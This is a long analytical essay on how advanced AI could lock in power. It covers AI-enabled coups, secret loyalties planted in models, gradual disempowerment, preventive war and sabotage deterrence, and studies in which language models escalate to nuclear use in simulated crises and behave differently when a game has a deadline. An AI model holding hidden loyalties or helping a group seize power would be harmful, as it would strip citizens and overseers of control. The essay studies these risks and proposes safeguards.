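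How safe this would make weaker powers depends partly on whether they act together. Suppose an attacker needs ten times the defender's resources to win. A country with 90 per cent of the world's resources could not conquer a single rival that held the other 10 per cent. But if that 10 per cent were split equally among ten countries, the larger country could conquer them one at a time, unless they defended one another.

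A division of power would be permanent only if defence kept its advantage through every later invention, up to technological maturity. Castles and trenches both favoured defenders for a while, until attackers found ways to overcome them. A lasting defensive advantage seems unlikely on Earth, where a missile can reach any country within an hour. It is more plausible between stars, since an attacker would have to cross an enormous distance to reach a defender with the resources of a whole star system.

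Most resources are in space. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches Earth, so a country that could collect the rest would have far more energy than all of today's economies combined. A country with a temporary lead could make it last by claiming these resources first. Even if it produced 90 per cent of world output, others could otherwise eventually catch up as technology approached its limits. But if it had already claimed 90 per cent of the solar system's resources, the others would together have only a ninth as much, even after matching its technology.

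The rule for dividing space could matter as much as the size of anyone's lead. For example, one country might have 60 per cent of the world's income, 5 per cent of its people and the only spacecraft able to settle other star systems. If settlers could keep whatever they reached first, that country might get nearly everything. An auction would give it roughly 60 per cent, and an equal share per person would give it 5 per cent. People could later sell or give away their shares, but what they had to offer would still depend on the original division.

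There might be little time to choose a rule for dividing up other star systems. MacAskill estimates that the Sun's total energy output over a few minutes or hours would be enough to send small, very fast spacecraft to every star system in the galaxy. Each could carry an AGI and tiny robots to build an industrial base on arrival. If that became possible soon after an intelligence explosion, a lead of a few months could determine who owned most of the galaxy.

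If ownership were divided among many, there would be more room for different values than under a singleton, and one owner's mistakes would not ruin everything. But no single owner could stop a wasteful race. Bostrom cites a model by Hanson in which competing colonists use up the resources of space in their hurry to claim more. A singleton could prevent that, as could an agreement that all the competitors could enforce.

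## Political institutions that can no longer be changed

A government could make its own institutions permanent without first dominating the world. In Forethought's essay on persistent path dependence, MacAskill points out that a single country could use AI to enforce a constitution at home. The constitution would last if that country later came to dominate the others, or if it could always keep its share of world power. Many rulers have wanted their institutions to last forever, so it makes sense to start with what stopped them.

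### How long constitutions last

*The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2007) tracked 792 constitutions that independent states adopted between 1789 and 2006. They lasted 17 years on average. The paper estimates that half of constitutions are gone by the age of 18 and only 19 per cent reach 50. The same researchers' later book, *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, puts the halfway point at 19 years. Constitutions lasted 32 years on average in Western Europe, but about 12 in Latin America and 10 in Africa. The overall average fell from 21 years before the First World War to 12 years afterwards.

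These figures imply that a constitution has about a 3.8 per cent chance of ending each year until it is 18, and about 3 per cent between 18 and 50. Older constitutions are a little safer than young ones, but far from permanent. Sweden replaced one in 1974 after 165 years. Thomas Jefferson thought constitutions should expire often because the dead should not rule the living, as the Illinois News Bureau recounts, but the United States Constitution has been in force since 1789 and is the oldest in the world. At a steady risk of 3 per cent a year, a constitution would have only about a 1 in 1,400 chance of lasting that long, so luck alone probably doesn't explain its survival.

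The lifespan of a constitution is only a rough guide to how long a group stays in power or a set of rules stays in force. The Dominican Republic had 29 constitutions after 1844 but was steadily authoritarian for most of that time. Chile kept the constitution that General Pinochet introduced in 1980, with large amendments, after it returned to democracy.

### Four things that have ended regimes

Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* discusses four causes of instability that have overlapped in the past, one of which is foreign intervention. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years because Germany lost the war, and the Aztec empire lasted about a century before the Spanish and their local allies destroyed it. Outsiders can also unsettle a regime without invading. Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in communism partly because people in freer countries were obviously richer and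 happier. Japan had almost completely given up guns, but took them up again after an American fleet arrived in 1853.

AI would not remove outside pressure as a cause of political change while rival states remained. A government could use AI to censor news from abroad, but it would still have to keep up with foreign armies, and faster technical progress would make falling behind more dangerous. Outside pressure would end only if one power or a world government controlled everything, or if defence became far easier than attack.

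AI could make a leader's death less of a threat to a regime, since an AI system can go on enforcing a dead ruler's wishes. Sandberg estimates that dictators would last only about four years longer if they did not age, which suggests that ageing limits their rule less than one might think. But MacAskill notes that people who could live indefinitely would have much more to gain from staying in power, even if they cared nothing for what happened after their deaths.

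New technologies and ideas would probably become more of a threat at first, because AI would produce them faster. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think a coalition that was already dominant and had as many loyal AI systems as it wanted could survive such shocks, because no invention is likely to help a powerless group enough to overthrow it. A state that could read every message might also suppress unwelcome ideas much faster than past rulers, who often took a long time even when they used force. The Albigensian Crusade killed about 200,000 Cathars, members of a dissenting Christian sect, between 1209 and 1229, but Catharism didn't disappear from Europe until about 1350.

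That leaves rebellion, which can succeed because the army or the police start it or stand aside, or because the rebels are strong enough to win anyway. The first kind has been the greater danger to dictators. The political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Insiders removed 205 of them in coups, popular uprisings removed 32, and foreign intervention removed 16. These figures are for leaders rather than regimes, and a coup often replaces one general with another. Still, AI systems that replaced the soldiers and officials who carry out coups could remove the most common way for a dictator to fall.

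### Rulers need people who can refuse

In August 1991, elite Soviet troops refused to storm the Russian parliament, and a coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within three days. Every ruler so far has needed soldiers to fight, officials to administer and workers to pay taxes, any of whom can refuse.

Ordinary people may have gained the vote because elites depended on them. Von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams?*, argues that elites shared power mostly because they needed willing recruits for mass armies, taxes to pay for wars, and an educated workforce in return. Most European laws on universal suffrage came around the time of major wars. Acemoglu and Robinson put more weight on the fear of revolution, which von Knebel doubts was the main cause. Under either explanation, a ruler with an automated army and economy would have less reason to share power, because they would have less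 need of recruits and less fear of crowds.

Written constitutions depend on the same power to refuse. A president who ignores a court can usually overpower the judges. Elkins and colleagues explain that a constitution restrains him by making clear when he has broken the rules, so that people who would be afraid to resist alone can expect others to join them. If the president no longer needs those people, their ability to agree that he has broken the rules matters much less.

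Suppose that a coup needs ten military commanders to obey, and that each independently has a 90 per cent chance of doing so. The chance that all ten obey is about 35 per cent. If AI systems that always obey replace seven of the commanders, that chance rises to 73 per cent. If copies of a single AI model replace all ten, they would all refuse or all obey, depending on whether the model was trained to refuse illegal orders or to obey the president. Real commanders' decisions are not independent, because they watch what the others do, but replacing many people with one model would still make the outcome depend heavily on that model's training.

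*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that a small group could use AI to seize power, even in an established democracy. The paper assumes that AI will match or surpass the best human experts in areas such as strategy, cyberattack and weapons development, and will be able to replace the people whose cooperation coups have always required. The group could gain control of the AI in three ways. A head of state could insist that the government's AI systems obey him personally. Someone inside an AI company could give its systems a secret loyalty, which those systems might pass on to the successors they help build. Or a few people could have sole access to systems much more capable than anyone else's.

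The proposed safeguards address these dangers fairly directly. Companies would train AI to refuse to help with a coup, and military systems would have to follow the law even if an official ordered otherwise. Independent experts would check models for secret loyalties, and strong security would make the models hard to tamper with. Several branches of government would share access to the most capable systems, and armed forces would buy from more than one supplier. In the example of the ten commanders, using several suppliers would restore some of the separate chances of refusal.

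At the end of 2026, armies still consist mostly of people, so a plotter who controlled every chatbot in the country would still need people to seize places such as airports. This gives governments limited time to prepare. A president who wanted personally loyal AI would also have authority over many of the inspectors who check for it, so the rules against it would need strong defenders outside the executive before AI took over much of the state's work.

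### Losing influence without a coup

Citizens could also lose control of the state without anyone seizing power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) distinguishes two reasons states and markets serve people's interests. One is that people act deliberately, for example by voting, striking or boycotting a company. The other is that institutions need people's work, which is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society where they don't.

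Pay for human labour has made up around 60 per cent of the American economy for over a century. If AI replaced most of that labour, a government might get most of its revenue from taxes on AI profits and have little reason to keep its citizens educated, healthy or satisfied. Companies that gained from replacing workers could use the money to influence laws and public opinion, which would let them replace more workers. Past governments could treat people appallingly, but they depended on their citizens and tended to collapse if they failed to meet basic needs. Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI would remove this dependence, and say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent this.

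Garfinkel draws a similar conclusion from the economic history of democracy. States have existed for about 5,000 years, but democracy has been common for only about two centuries, and centuries-long trends often reverse. In Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, landowners resisted democracy because poor voters wanted their land. Industrialists had less to fear, since a factory is harder to divide than an estate and its owner can threaten to build the next one elsewhere. They also benefited from some of what voters demanded, such as schools. Widespread automation could give the rich reason to resist democracy again, because many people would live on welfare payments and want more redistribution, while the rich would gain nothing from paying for it. Garfinkel would bet against democracy in the long run, but warns that theories of this kind are very hard to confirm.

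Oil states offer a partial test of how AI revenue could affect political institutions. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes a tax on the use of AI, argues that governments living on oil revenue have little incentive to look after their people. It goes too far in claiming that most citizens of countries such as Saudi Arabia live in abject poverty. Saudi citizens are better described as comfortable but politically powerless, since their government has given them subsidies and public jobs but no vote on who rules them. Norway also became rich from oil but remained a democracy, probably because its democratic institutions were already strong. If AI revenue works in the same way, the strength of a country's institutions before automation will greatly affect whether it remains a democracy.

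Jedlička criticises such scenarios for leaving out resistance. He expects people to organise for and against AI, possibly with serious conflict, and thinks much of this could happen before the most advanced systems exist, because people react to what they expect. Gradual change gives them time to react. In the interview *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), Garfinkel says that institutions are more likely to prepare for a problem they can see coming, but cites climate change as an example of how little they may do even then.

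According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment has to explain why attempts to correct it would fail. The explanation is simple for a coup, because the new rulers' AI systems would prevent any correction. It is harder for gradual disempowerment, because people who lose their jobs do not automatically lose their votes, and a majority could tax AI companies and share out the proceeds. The loss would become permanent only if votes also stopped influencing government, which can happen. Von Knebel cites a finding by Boese and colleagues that only about a fifth of democracies that start to become autocratic avoid a breakdown. Those governments still needed workers and soldiers, so the finding also shows that such dependence has never guaranteed democracy's survival.

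### How governments used AI in 2026

Research on existing government systems gives some idea of which protections fail first. In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) compared six of these systems: a network of licence-plate readers in the United States, British police vans with live facial recognition, SlimmeCheck in the Netherlands, Lavender in Israel, the Integrated Joint Operations Platform in China and Sfera in Russia. They found that the same features make authoritarian practices easier in both democracies and autocracies, though in different combinations. They had expected these features to differ greatly between the two.

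Some governments had given the police administrative data from many sources. Gaps in the law meant that it failed to deter misuse, and some systems recorded traits that identify members of vulnerable groups. Staff often did not follow the rules on human oversight. This matters for the power to refuse, because requiring a person to approve each decision gives little protection if that person approves everything. Splitting a system between many organisations did not necessarily help, since it could leave nobody clearly responsible.

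The study covers only six systems, selected partly because enough public information about them existed. It cannot show how common these problems are, or that AI has kept any government in power. All six systems still depend on people to act on their output. Some governments also still correct their mistakes. Amsterdam abandoned SlimmeCheck, a tool for spotting possible welfare fraud, after it proved biased in a trial. Abandoning it would have been harder if the city could no longer process claims without it.

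### Ten secure years, then twenty

A regime could make its control permanent in stages, using each period of secure power to prepare a longer one. MacAskill calls this lock-in escape velocity. For example, the regime might spend the first 10 years putting loyal AI systems into the police, the next 20 automating the army, and the following 40 learning how to stop those systems from drifting from their original goals.

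Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman give three reasons why such a gradual process would be easier to start than permanent control. The government could spread the cost over time, begin before anyone had invented everything it would eventually need, and decide later which laws or values to make permanent.

Each step could also look reasonable. MacAskill expects an intelligence explosion to create new dangers, such as biological weapons that many people could make, and a government might introduce mass surveillance to guard against these dangers. It could then use the same surveillance against its opponents. If this kept its leaders in power for a decade, they would have the usual reasons to want another, such as protecting their achievements or themselves.

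But security would have to improve greatly. For each stage to have a 95 per cent chance of success, the yearly risk of losing power must be about 0.5 per cent in the first decade, roughly a seventh of the risk a young constitution faces. It must fall to 0.13 per cent in the 40-year stage and to about 0.001 per cent in the tenth stage, which lasts more than 5,000 years. Even then the regime would probably fall eventually, because the 5 per cent risk recurs at every stage. To have a good chance of never falling, it would also have to reduce the risk per stage. If that risk were 10 per cent in the first stage and halved at each later stage, the regime would have about an 81 per cent chance of lasting forever.

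Nothing in the history of constitutions resembles permanent lock-in. A constitution's yearly risk of ending falls only from about 3.8 to 3 per cent as it ages, so time alone adds little security. The argument for permanence assumes that AI would change this, but the first stages of lock-in would probably come while technology was changing fastest and the regime was least secure.

### Where such a regime might break

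A regime that automates its soldiers can still face a struggle over who commands them. Suppose seven people share control of a country's AI systems and decide by majority vote. Any four could turn the systems against the other three, so each member has a reason to act first. Insiders removed most of the dictators who lost power unconstitutionally, so the threat from insiders is the best reason to doubt that a new regime would survive its first years. It is a weaker reason to doubt that a regime could become permanent later, because one member might defeat the rest, or all seven might have the AI enforce a power-sharing agreement, which would itself be hard to change.

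Mass surveillance also doesn't ensure good government. Cameras can show where protesters are gathering without revealing why a harvest failed. Autocrats have often made poor decisions because subordinates were afraid to bring them bad news. Von Knebel expects AI to reduce this disadvantage by processing information for them. It may, but frightened people can falsify the data that AI relies on, and chatbots already tend to flatter their users. Still, incompetence has mostly brought down regimes by driving away supporters or exposing weakness to foreign rivals. A regime that no longer had to worry about losing supporters or being attacked by rivals might govern badly for a very long time.

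Citizens and courts can use AI as well. The handbook *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) includes proposals by Pitt and colleagues to improve the exchange of information between citizens and institutions, and by Nardelli and colleagues to help communities set goals and judge results together. A court might use AI to review every arrest in the country, which no human staff could do. This would check abuse as long as the police obeyed the court. If the police were machines that obeyed only the president, the court could still document abusive arrests but could not prevent them.

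### Democracies can entrench themselves too

AI could protect elections as effectively as it could abolish them. Germany's constitution already forbids any amendment that would abolish democracy or the protection of human dignity, but the ban only works if judges and officials uphold it. AI police that refused to arrest opposition candidates would make such a ban much harder to break. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think some stability of this kind may be essential for liberal democracy to survive in the long run.

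Constitutions seem to last longer when they are easy to amend. Elkins and colleagues estimate that an easily amended constitution has a 70 per cent chance of reaching the age of 50, compared with 13 per cent for one that is hard to amend. They argue that ambitious leaders discard a constitution when they cannot easily change it. Brazil's 1934 constitution barred President Getúlio Vargas from re-election in 1938, so he declared it void in 1937 and wrote another. In the 1990s, presidents in Brazil and Argentina had similar limits amended, and their constitutions survived.

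Rigid constitutions do not last long because leaders can break them, so this pattern might not hold if AI enforced the constitution. A leader who could not break it would have to live with even a very bad one. The United States Constitution is hard to amend, and has stayed usable partly because judges have filled in and reinterpreted its vague provisions. An AI system that enforced it exactly as people understood it in 1789 would have preserved slavery, at least until enough states agreed to an amendment. This strengthens the case for entrenching procedures, such as regular elections and a workable way to amend the rules, instead of present laws. The amendment procedure would need limits of its own, since presidents have used amendments to extend their time in office.

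Emergency powers, by contrast, should end unless someone renews them. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) proposes sunset clauses that automatically shut down AI systems introduced in an emergency, along with public reporting and independent boards that can withdraw permission to use them. A ruler with a loyal parliament could renew the permission every time, so the clauses would protect people best if renewal also required the consent of the opposition or the courts, and if the systems actually stopped working when permission expired.

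## A war whose effects cannot be undone

A regime with nothing to fear from its own citizens could still lose a war, and competition over AI might help start one. Most wars will make no foreseeable difference thousands of years later. The exceptions would be a war that killed everyone, one that destroyed civilisation so thoroughly that the survivors never rebuilt it, and one that permanently decided who governs.

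### Extinction, collapse and victory

No war has come close to causing extinction. The Second World War, the deadliest so far, killed about 3 per cent of the world's population. A large nuclear war could kill far more, mostly through famine, because smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests. In 2022 the climate scientist Lili Xia and colleagues estimated that more than five billion people could die after a war between the United States and Russia. Other researchers expect less smoke and a milder effect. Even if Xia's estimate is right, more than a billion people would survive, so nuclear weapons alone would probably not end humanity. Engineered diseases may be a greater danger, since they could spread to countries that had stayed out of the war.

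In a 2017 talk, Dafoe argued that most of the expected harm from war comes from wars that would kill a billion people or more. If each tenfold rise in the death toll makes a war only a third as likely, wars that kill 100 million people add over three times as much to the expected toll as wars that kill 10 million. Wars that kill a billion add over three times as much as those that kill 100 million. The record up to the world wars roughly fits this pattern, but no larger war has occurred, so nobody can check whether the pattern continues.

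The evidence on recovery is indirect but mostly encouraging. In 2002 the economists Donald Davis and David Weinstein found that the Japanese cities that American bombers had destroyed typically regained their former relative size within about 15 years. Even Hiroshima was back on its pre-war trend by around 1975. But these cities belonged to a country that could help them rebuild. After a worldwide collapse there would be no outside help, and the survivors would find less coal and oil near the surface than their ancestors did. They would, however, have books, scrap metal and crops that farmers had improved over thousands of years.

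The survivors would also have plenty of time to rebuild. About 10,000 years passed between the first farms and the first steam engines. If the survivors needed ten times as long, that would still be only a tenth of the million years or so that a typical mammal species lasts. Ord estimates the risk from natural disasters at 1 in 10,000 per century, which would give them about a 10 per cent chance of dying out before they finished, or more if their numbers stayed small. A collapse would therefore probably not be permanent. But a rebuilt civilisation might have very different values from ours, so the war could have lasting effects even if civilisation recovered.

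Some defeats have been permanent. Rome destroyed Carthage in 146 BC, and Carthage never returned as a rival power. But no victor has yet secured permanent rule, and the western Roman Empire fell about six centuries later. AI could change this if a victor used it to enforce its rule and prevent new rivals from arising.

Garfinkel has two doubts about the idea that AI could shape the long-run future by causing war. There has been too little research to show that AI will make the world less stable, and even a serious conflict may not matter in the very long run. His example is a "mid-sized war by historical standards", so he is not claiming that a nuclear war would have no lasting effects. The second doubt is a good reason not to count every conflict over AI as a turning point for civilisation. But the number of deaths is a poor guide to how long a war's effects last. A short war that left one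 side in sole control of advanced AI might kill relatively few people and still determine who governs for a very long time.

### Misjudged strength, first strikes and speed

War destroys lives and property, so some peaceful deal should always leave both sides better off. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon asks why rational leaders sometimes fail to find one. Part of his answer is that each side knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other does not, and has reasons to mislead the other about them.

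Before the war of 1904, Russia's leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff put its chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Since the two estimates added up to well over 100 per cent, Russia offered less than Japan thought it could win by fighting. Japan could not correct the mistake by describing its own strength, because Russia had no reason to believe the claim, and explaining its plans would have spoiled them. In 1914, German leaders likewise dismissed Russia's warnings that it would fight for Serbia, because Russia would have issued the same warnings if it were bluffing.

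AI could make governments more likely to misjudge a rival's capabilities. They can count tanks and ships by satellite, but they cannot see what an AI system inside a data centre has discovered. *AI and International Security*, a paper for OpenAI by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), asks whether AI will make significant scientific discoveries while leaving outsiders almost nothing to observe. If so, a government could badly underestimate a rival, or attack because it wrongly believed the rival had made a breakthrough.

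A first-strike advantage can cause war even when both sides have complete information. Fearon compares the problem to two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Suppose two states are competing for a prize worth 1, whichever strikes first has a 70 per cent chance of winning it, and each would lose 0.1 by fighting. Each could then expect 0.6 from attacking first, so each would need at least 0.6 to keep the peace. Those shares add up to 1.2, which is more than the prize is worth.

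Nuclear powers avoid this trap mainly by hiding some of their missiles in submarines, which could retaliate after any first strike. Pruet and colleagues imagine that by 2030 AI makes research on detecting submarines ten times faster. The decade to 2040 would then bring a century of progress at the old rate, before the last of the twelve Columbia-class submarines that the United States plans to build enters service. They don't predict this, and no breakthrough in detection has occurred. Even with better detection, an attacker would have to destroy nearly all the submarines at once to prevent retaliation.

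Not every improvement in attack has this effect. Fearon points out that some weapons mainly make total victory and total defeat more likely than stalemate. States that care most about survival may then be less willing to fight.

AI systems could also escalate a crisis faster than people can manage, which Dafoe describes as a "flash war". In cyberwarfare, waiting for human approval might mean losing, so armed forces would be tempted to let their systems respond on their own. In 1914, leaders had weeks to find a way out and still failed. If two automated systems responded to each other within seconds, a false alarm could lead to real attacks before anyone could telephone the other side.

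### When a rival is about to pull ahead

The other part of Fearon's answer is that states may be unable to trust each other to keep a deal, because nobody can force them to. This commitment problem is especially serious when power is shifting. Suppose two states must divide a prize worth 1 in each of two periods, and whoever wins a war takes everything from then on. The declining state would have an 80 per cent chance of winning a war in the first period but only 30 per cent in the second, and war would cost it c.

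If the declining state fights now, it can expect 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, minus c. If it keeps the peace, its rival can offer it at most the whole prize in the first period, which is worth 1. In the second period, the rival only has to match what the declining state could then get by fighting, which is 0.3 minus c. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.3 minus c, so the declining state attacks.

| Chance of winning in the second period | War now | Best peaceful offer | Choice |
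|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.6 − c | 1.3 − c | War |
| 60% | 1.6 − c | 1.6 − c | Either |
| 70% | 1.6 − c | 1.7 − c | Peace |

Both states would prefer to war a deal that gave the declining state all of the prize in the first period and 60 per cent of it in the second. The rising state might sincerely promise this, but once it had become stronger, it could get more by breaking the promise, and the declining state would know this in advance. If the declining state's chance of winning fell only to 70 per cent, no promise would be necessary, because the declining state could still defend a large enough share.

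The cost of war, c, cancels out in the table only while it is modest. The declining state's share in the second period cannot fall below zero, so peace is always worth at least 1 to it. If c is more than 0.6, war is worth less than 1, and even the steep fall to 30 per cent does not lead to an attack. The high cost of nuclear war is therefore the best reason to expect nuclear powers to tolerate large shifts in power. A technology that seemed to make a nuclear first strike safe would be very dangerous because it would lower the cost they expect from war.

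A state that expects its rival to reach AGI first could be in the position of the declining state. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a forum post that applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence, concludes that war is a significant risk before either side builds it. The state could attack without being certain that it will decline. In the example, it would attack if it saw more than a 40 per cent chance that its probability of victory would fall to 30 per cent, and otherwise expected that probability to stay at 80 per cent.

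The belief that AI will settle the long-run future makes the problem worse. Suppose that the time after the shift lasts nine periods instead of one. Then even a small fall in the chance of winning, from 80 to 70 per cent, leads to war, because fighting at once is worth 8 − c, while peace is worth at most 1 + 9 × 0.7 − c = 7.3 − c. People who warn that the first country to build AGI will rule forever may therefore give other countries a reason to attack it.

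Pruet and colleagues argue that a state that is behind in AI has little reason to attack its rival if the benefits of AI arrive gradually, since it would lose more from a war than from waiting. But if AI suddenly gave the rival a decisive advantage, attacking first could look safer.

The example leaves out a large obstacle to preventive war, which is that the attack might fail. Bombing a data centre may delay a rival by months without destroying what its researchers know. The state that is behind in AI may also be weaker in other ways. China, for instance, could not assume it had an 80 per cent chance of defeating the United States today. A government that expected to lose both now and later would have more reason to bargain, hide or build defences.

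Even without a deliberate attack, a race can raise the risk of war. Dafoe compares it to an auction in which every bidder pays, including those who lose. In a simple version with two rational bidders, each gives up on average a third of what the prize is worth to it. If a leader thought that winning the AI race would be as great an improvement on the present as the present is on nuclear war, that leader might accept up to a 33 per cent chance of nuclear war to win. Dafoe takes some comfort from this limit. But such auctions can raise far more than the prize is worth, and real leaders may accept more risk because they overestimate their chances, care about honour, or think that their own side is behaving more safely than the other.

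### Deterrence by sabotage

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a way for rival states to deter one another from racing to superintelligence. Their paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*, calls it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state made an aggressive bid for dominance through AI, others would sabotage its projects, starting with covert cyberattacks and escalating to strikes on data centres if necessary. Each state would know this and so would not make the attempt. As Pruet and colleagues summarise it, the paper argues that other states would face an unacceptable threat from both the prospect of one state's dominance and the risk that a state loses control of its AI.

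The proposal addresses the commitment problem directly, because a leader does not have to promise restraint if its rivals can stop it from pulling ahead. Sabotage also takes far fewer resources than war. An attacker might wreck a training run with little effort and without killing anyone.

Critics, including researchers at RAND, have questioned the comparison with nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an obvious attack, while a state that relies on sabotage has to act before its rival finishes, using intelligence about the rival's software that may be wrong. No clear line separates an ordinary commercial model from a bid for dominance. The threat of sabotage also gives the leader a reason to bury its data centres, spread its computing over many sites and keep its progress secret, all of which would make rivals more nervous.

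States might also have to repeat the sabotage. Suppose that each attack delays a project by a year and has a 5 per cent chance of starting a war. After ten attacks the chance of war is about 40 per cent, and the project may be only ten years late. The delay might be worth that risk if the states used it to reach an agreement. As a permanent arrangement, repeated sabotage looks much less stable than nuclear deterrence, which works only as long as nobody has to carry out the threat.

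### Language models in simulated crises

Several recent studies put language models in charge of imaginary states. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. In each turn, both sides announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. Their options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, and opponents backed down after only 25 per cent of nuclear threats or attacks.

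In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 rarely used nuclear weapons and lost every time, but when the game had a fixed end, it used them in every game and won 75 per cent. A safety test without a deadline could therefore have been very misleading about the model. All-out nuclear war happened three times. In two of those cases, GPT-5.2 had chosen a less extreme action, but the simulation randomly escalated it to represent accidents in a real crisis.

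*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) found much less nuclear use. The researchers gave eight models multiple-choice questions based on 151 expert-written scenarios and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of answers, but they chose nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent.

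A game offers many chances to use a weapon, which explains part of the difference. Payne's games contained about 31 decisions on average, counting both sides. If each decision had a 2 per cent chance of leading to nuclear use, 47 per cent of games would include it. For 95 per cent of games to include it, the chance per decision would have to be about 9 per cent. The rest of the gap probably comes from the scenarios and from the way opponents provoked each other, which a single question cannot reproduce.

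The answers were also inconsistent. When Jensen and colleagues asked the same escalation question five times, a model gave the same answer every time in only 43 per cent of cases. In 24 per cent, it chose a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear one in others. Models chose a nuclear threat or attack in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea, compared with 10 per cent when advising the United States. Some of that gap may reflect real differences in military doctrine.

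In a simpler experiment, Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, tested when models attack at all by having pairs of them choose between attacking and doing nothing in each round. Attacking a peaceful opponent was the best outcome and being attacked while peaceful was the worst, much as for Fearon's gunslingers. War broke out in 65 per cent of games, but in only 42.5 per cent when the models could exchange messages. The rate was 81 per cent with three players and 100 per cent when the models knew that the game would end after ten rounds.

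The timing suggests that most of the reduction in wars came from the prospect of exchanging messages rather than from their content. Nearly all the wars began in the first round, with or without messaging, and the models could not read each other's messages until the second.

These studies are weak evidence about how states behave. The models do not fear death, answer to voters or consult allies, and they have learned from a large Cold War literature that treats nuclear weapons as usable. The instructions can also produce the result. In Payne's games about a rising and a declining power, the scenario included a warning that the opportunity might not come again. This may explain why the models always reasoned that they should act before the balance shifted, a result that seems to support Fearon. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, though they cite an earlier wargame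 between the United States and China in which models could be more aggressive than national-security experts.

The studies are more useful as a warning about AI advisers. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks (2026)* describes a 2024 experiment in which all five models tested tended to escalate, and a 2025 experiment with similar results for 12 newer models. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. A president could keep that promise and still choose from options written by a model, without knowing that the same model might have recommended something else a minute later.

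### How AI could make war less likely

If wars happen partly because states misjudge each other, better information should prevent some of them. In 1904, an accurate estimate of Japan's army might have persuaded Russia to compromise. AI could help governments combine scattered evidence, test their assumptions and find deals that negotiators had missed.

However, information about how to win a war can change who is likely to win it. If both sides learn that one has a 60 per cent chance of victory, they can bargain on that basis, but if one side learns where the other's submarines are, the odds change. Pruet and colleagues warn that better awareness can encourage a state to attack by making it confident of success or exposing a weakness in its rival's defences.

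Arms control inspectors must see enough to catch cheating, but a state that shows them too much becomes easier to attack. An AI inspector could ease this trade-off by examining secret material, reporting only whether the state had kept to the agreement, and then erasing everything it had seen. Both sides would have to trust that the inspector had no hidden loyalty, which nobody can yet guarantee.

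A rising state can also make itself less threatening. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, points out that states have created demilitarised zones and given up weapons programmes to avoid being attacked. In the two-period example, the rising state could prevent war by limiting its own growth so that its rival's chance of winning never fell below 60 per cent. It would gain from doing so, because war would leave it with an expected 0.4 minus its war costs, while peace with this limit would give it at least 0.4.

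The leader in AI might therefore benefit from stopping short of AGI, or from sharing control of it, if its rival could be sure that the limit would hold. This assurance is harder to provide than in a demilitarised zone, where tanks are easy to see and take time to return. An AI company could resume a paused project in secret, perhaps within days. If the rival would discover this only once the new system was running, it would have almost as much reason to attack as without an agreement.

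## A brief chance to build an international order

A country that leads in AI could make its promises of restraint more believable by giving institutions the power to enforce them. Victors in major wars have faced much the same problem, because weaker states had to decide whether to trust a country that could suddenly do almost as it liked. *After Victory* (Ikenberry, 2000) argues that such a victor can dominate the other states, abandon them, or bind itself and them through institutions that limit how each can use its power.

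### Why a victor might limit its own power

Suppose 100 units of benefit are available in each of two periods, but coercion and resistance waste 20 whenever the leading state dominates. In the first period, the leader takes 60 and leaves 20 for the others. Its power then declines, as victors' power usually has, so each side gets 40 in the second. Over both periods, the leader gets 100 and the others get 60. Institutions that avoided the waste and divided the benefits 55 to 45 in each period would give the leader 110 and the others 90. The leader would get 5 less in the first period, while it was strong, but 15 more in the second, after its power had declined.

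Ikenberry thinks such a bargain is more likely when there is a large gap in power and when the states are democracies. A very strong state is better able to give up immediate gains for later ones, and its weaker partners have more to fear from domination or abandonment. Democracies' commitments to shared institutions tend to be harder to undo. If the bargain works, international politics becomes a little more like an election, where the loser can accept the result because the winner can't use one victory to stay in power permanently.

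| Settlement | Leading state | Gap in power | Type of government | First war between major members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1815 | Britain | Moderate | Mostly monarchies | 1854 |
| 1919 | United States | Large, mainly economic | Mixed | 1939 |
| 1945, Western countries only | United States | Very large | Mostly democracies | None so far |

The pattern fits the theory, but three cases cannot establish it, and 1919 fits poorly. President Wilson wanted to bind the United States to the League of Nations, and the other main victors were democracies too. The plan failed in the US Senate, where the final vote in 1920 was 49 to 35 in favor, seven short of the required two-thirds. Democracy can make it harder for a country to make a promise in the first place, even if it may also make the promise harder to break. Under the same two-thirds rule, a treaty on AI would need 67 votes in the Senate today.

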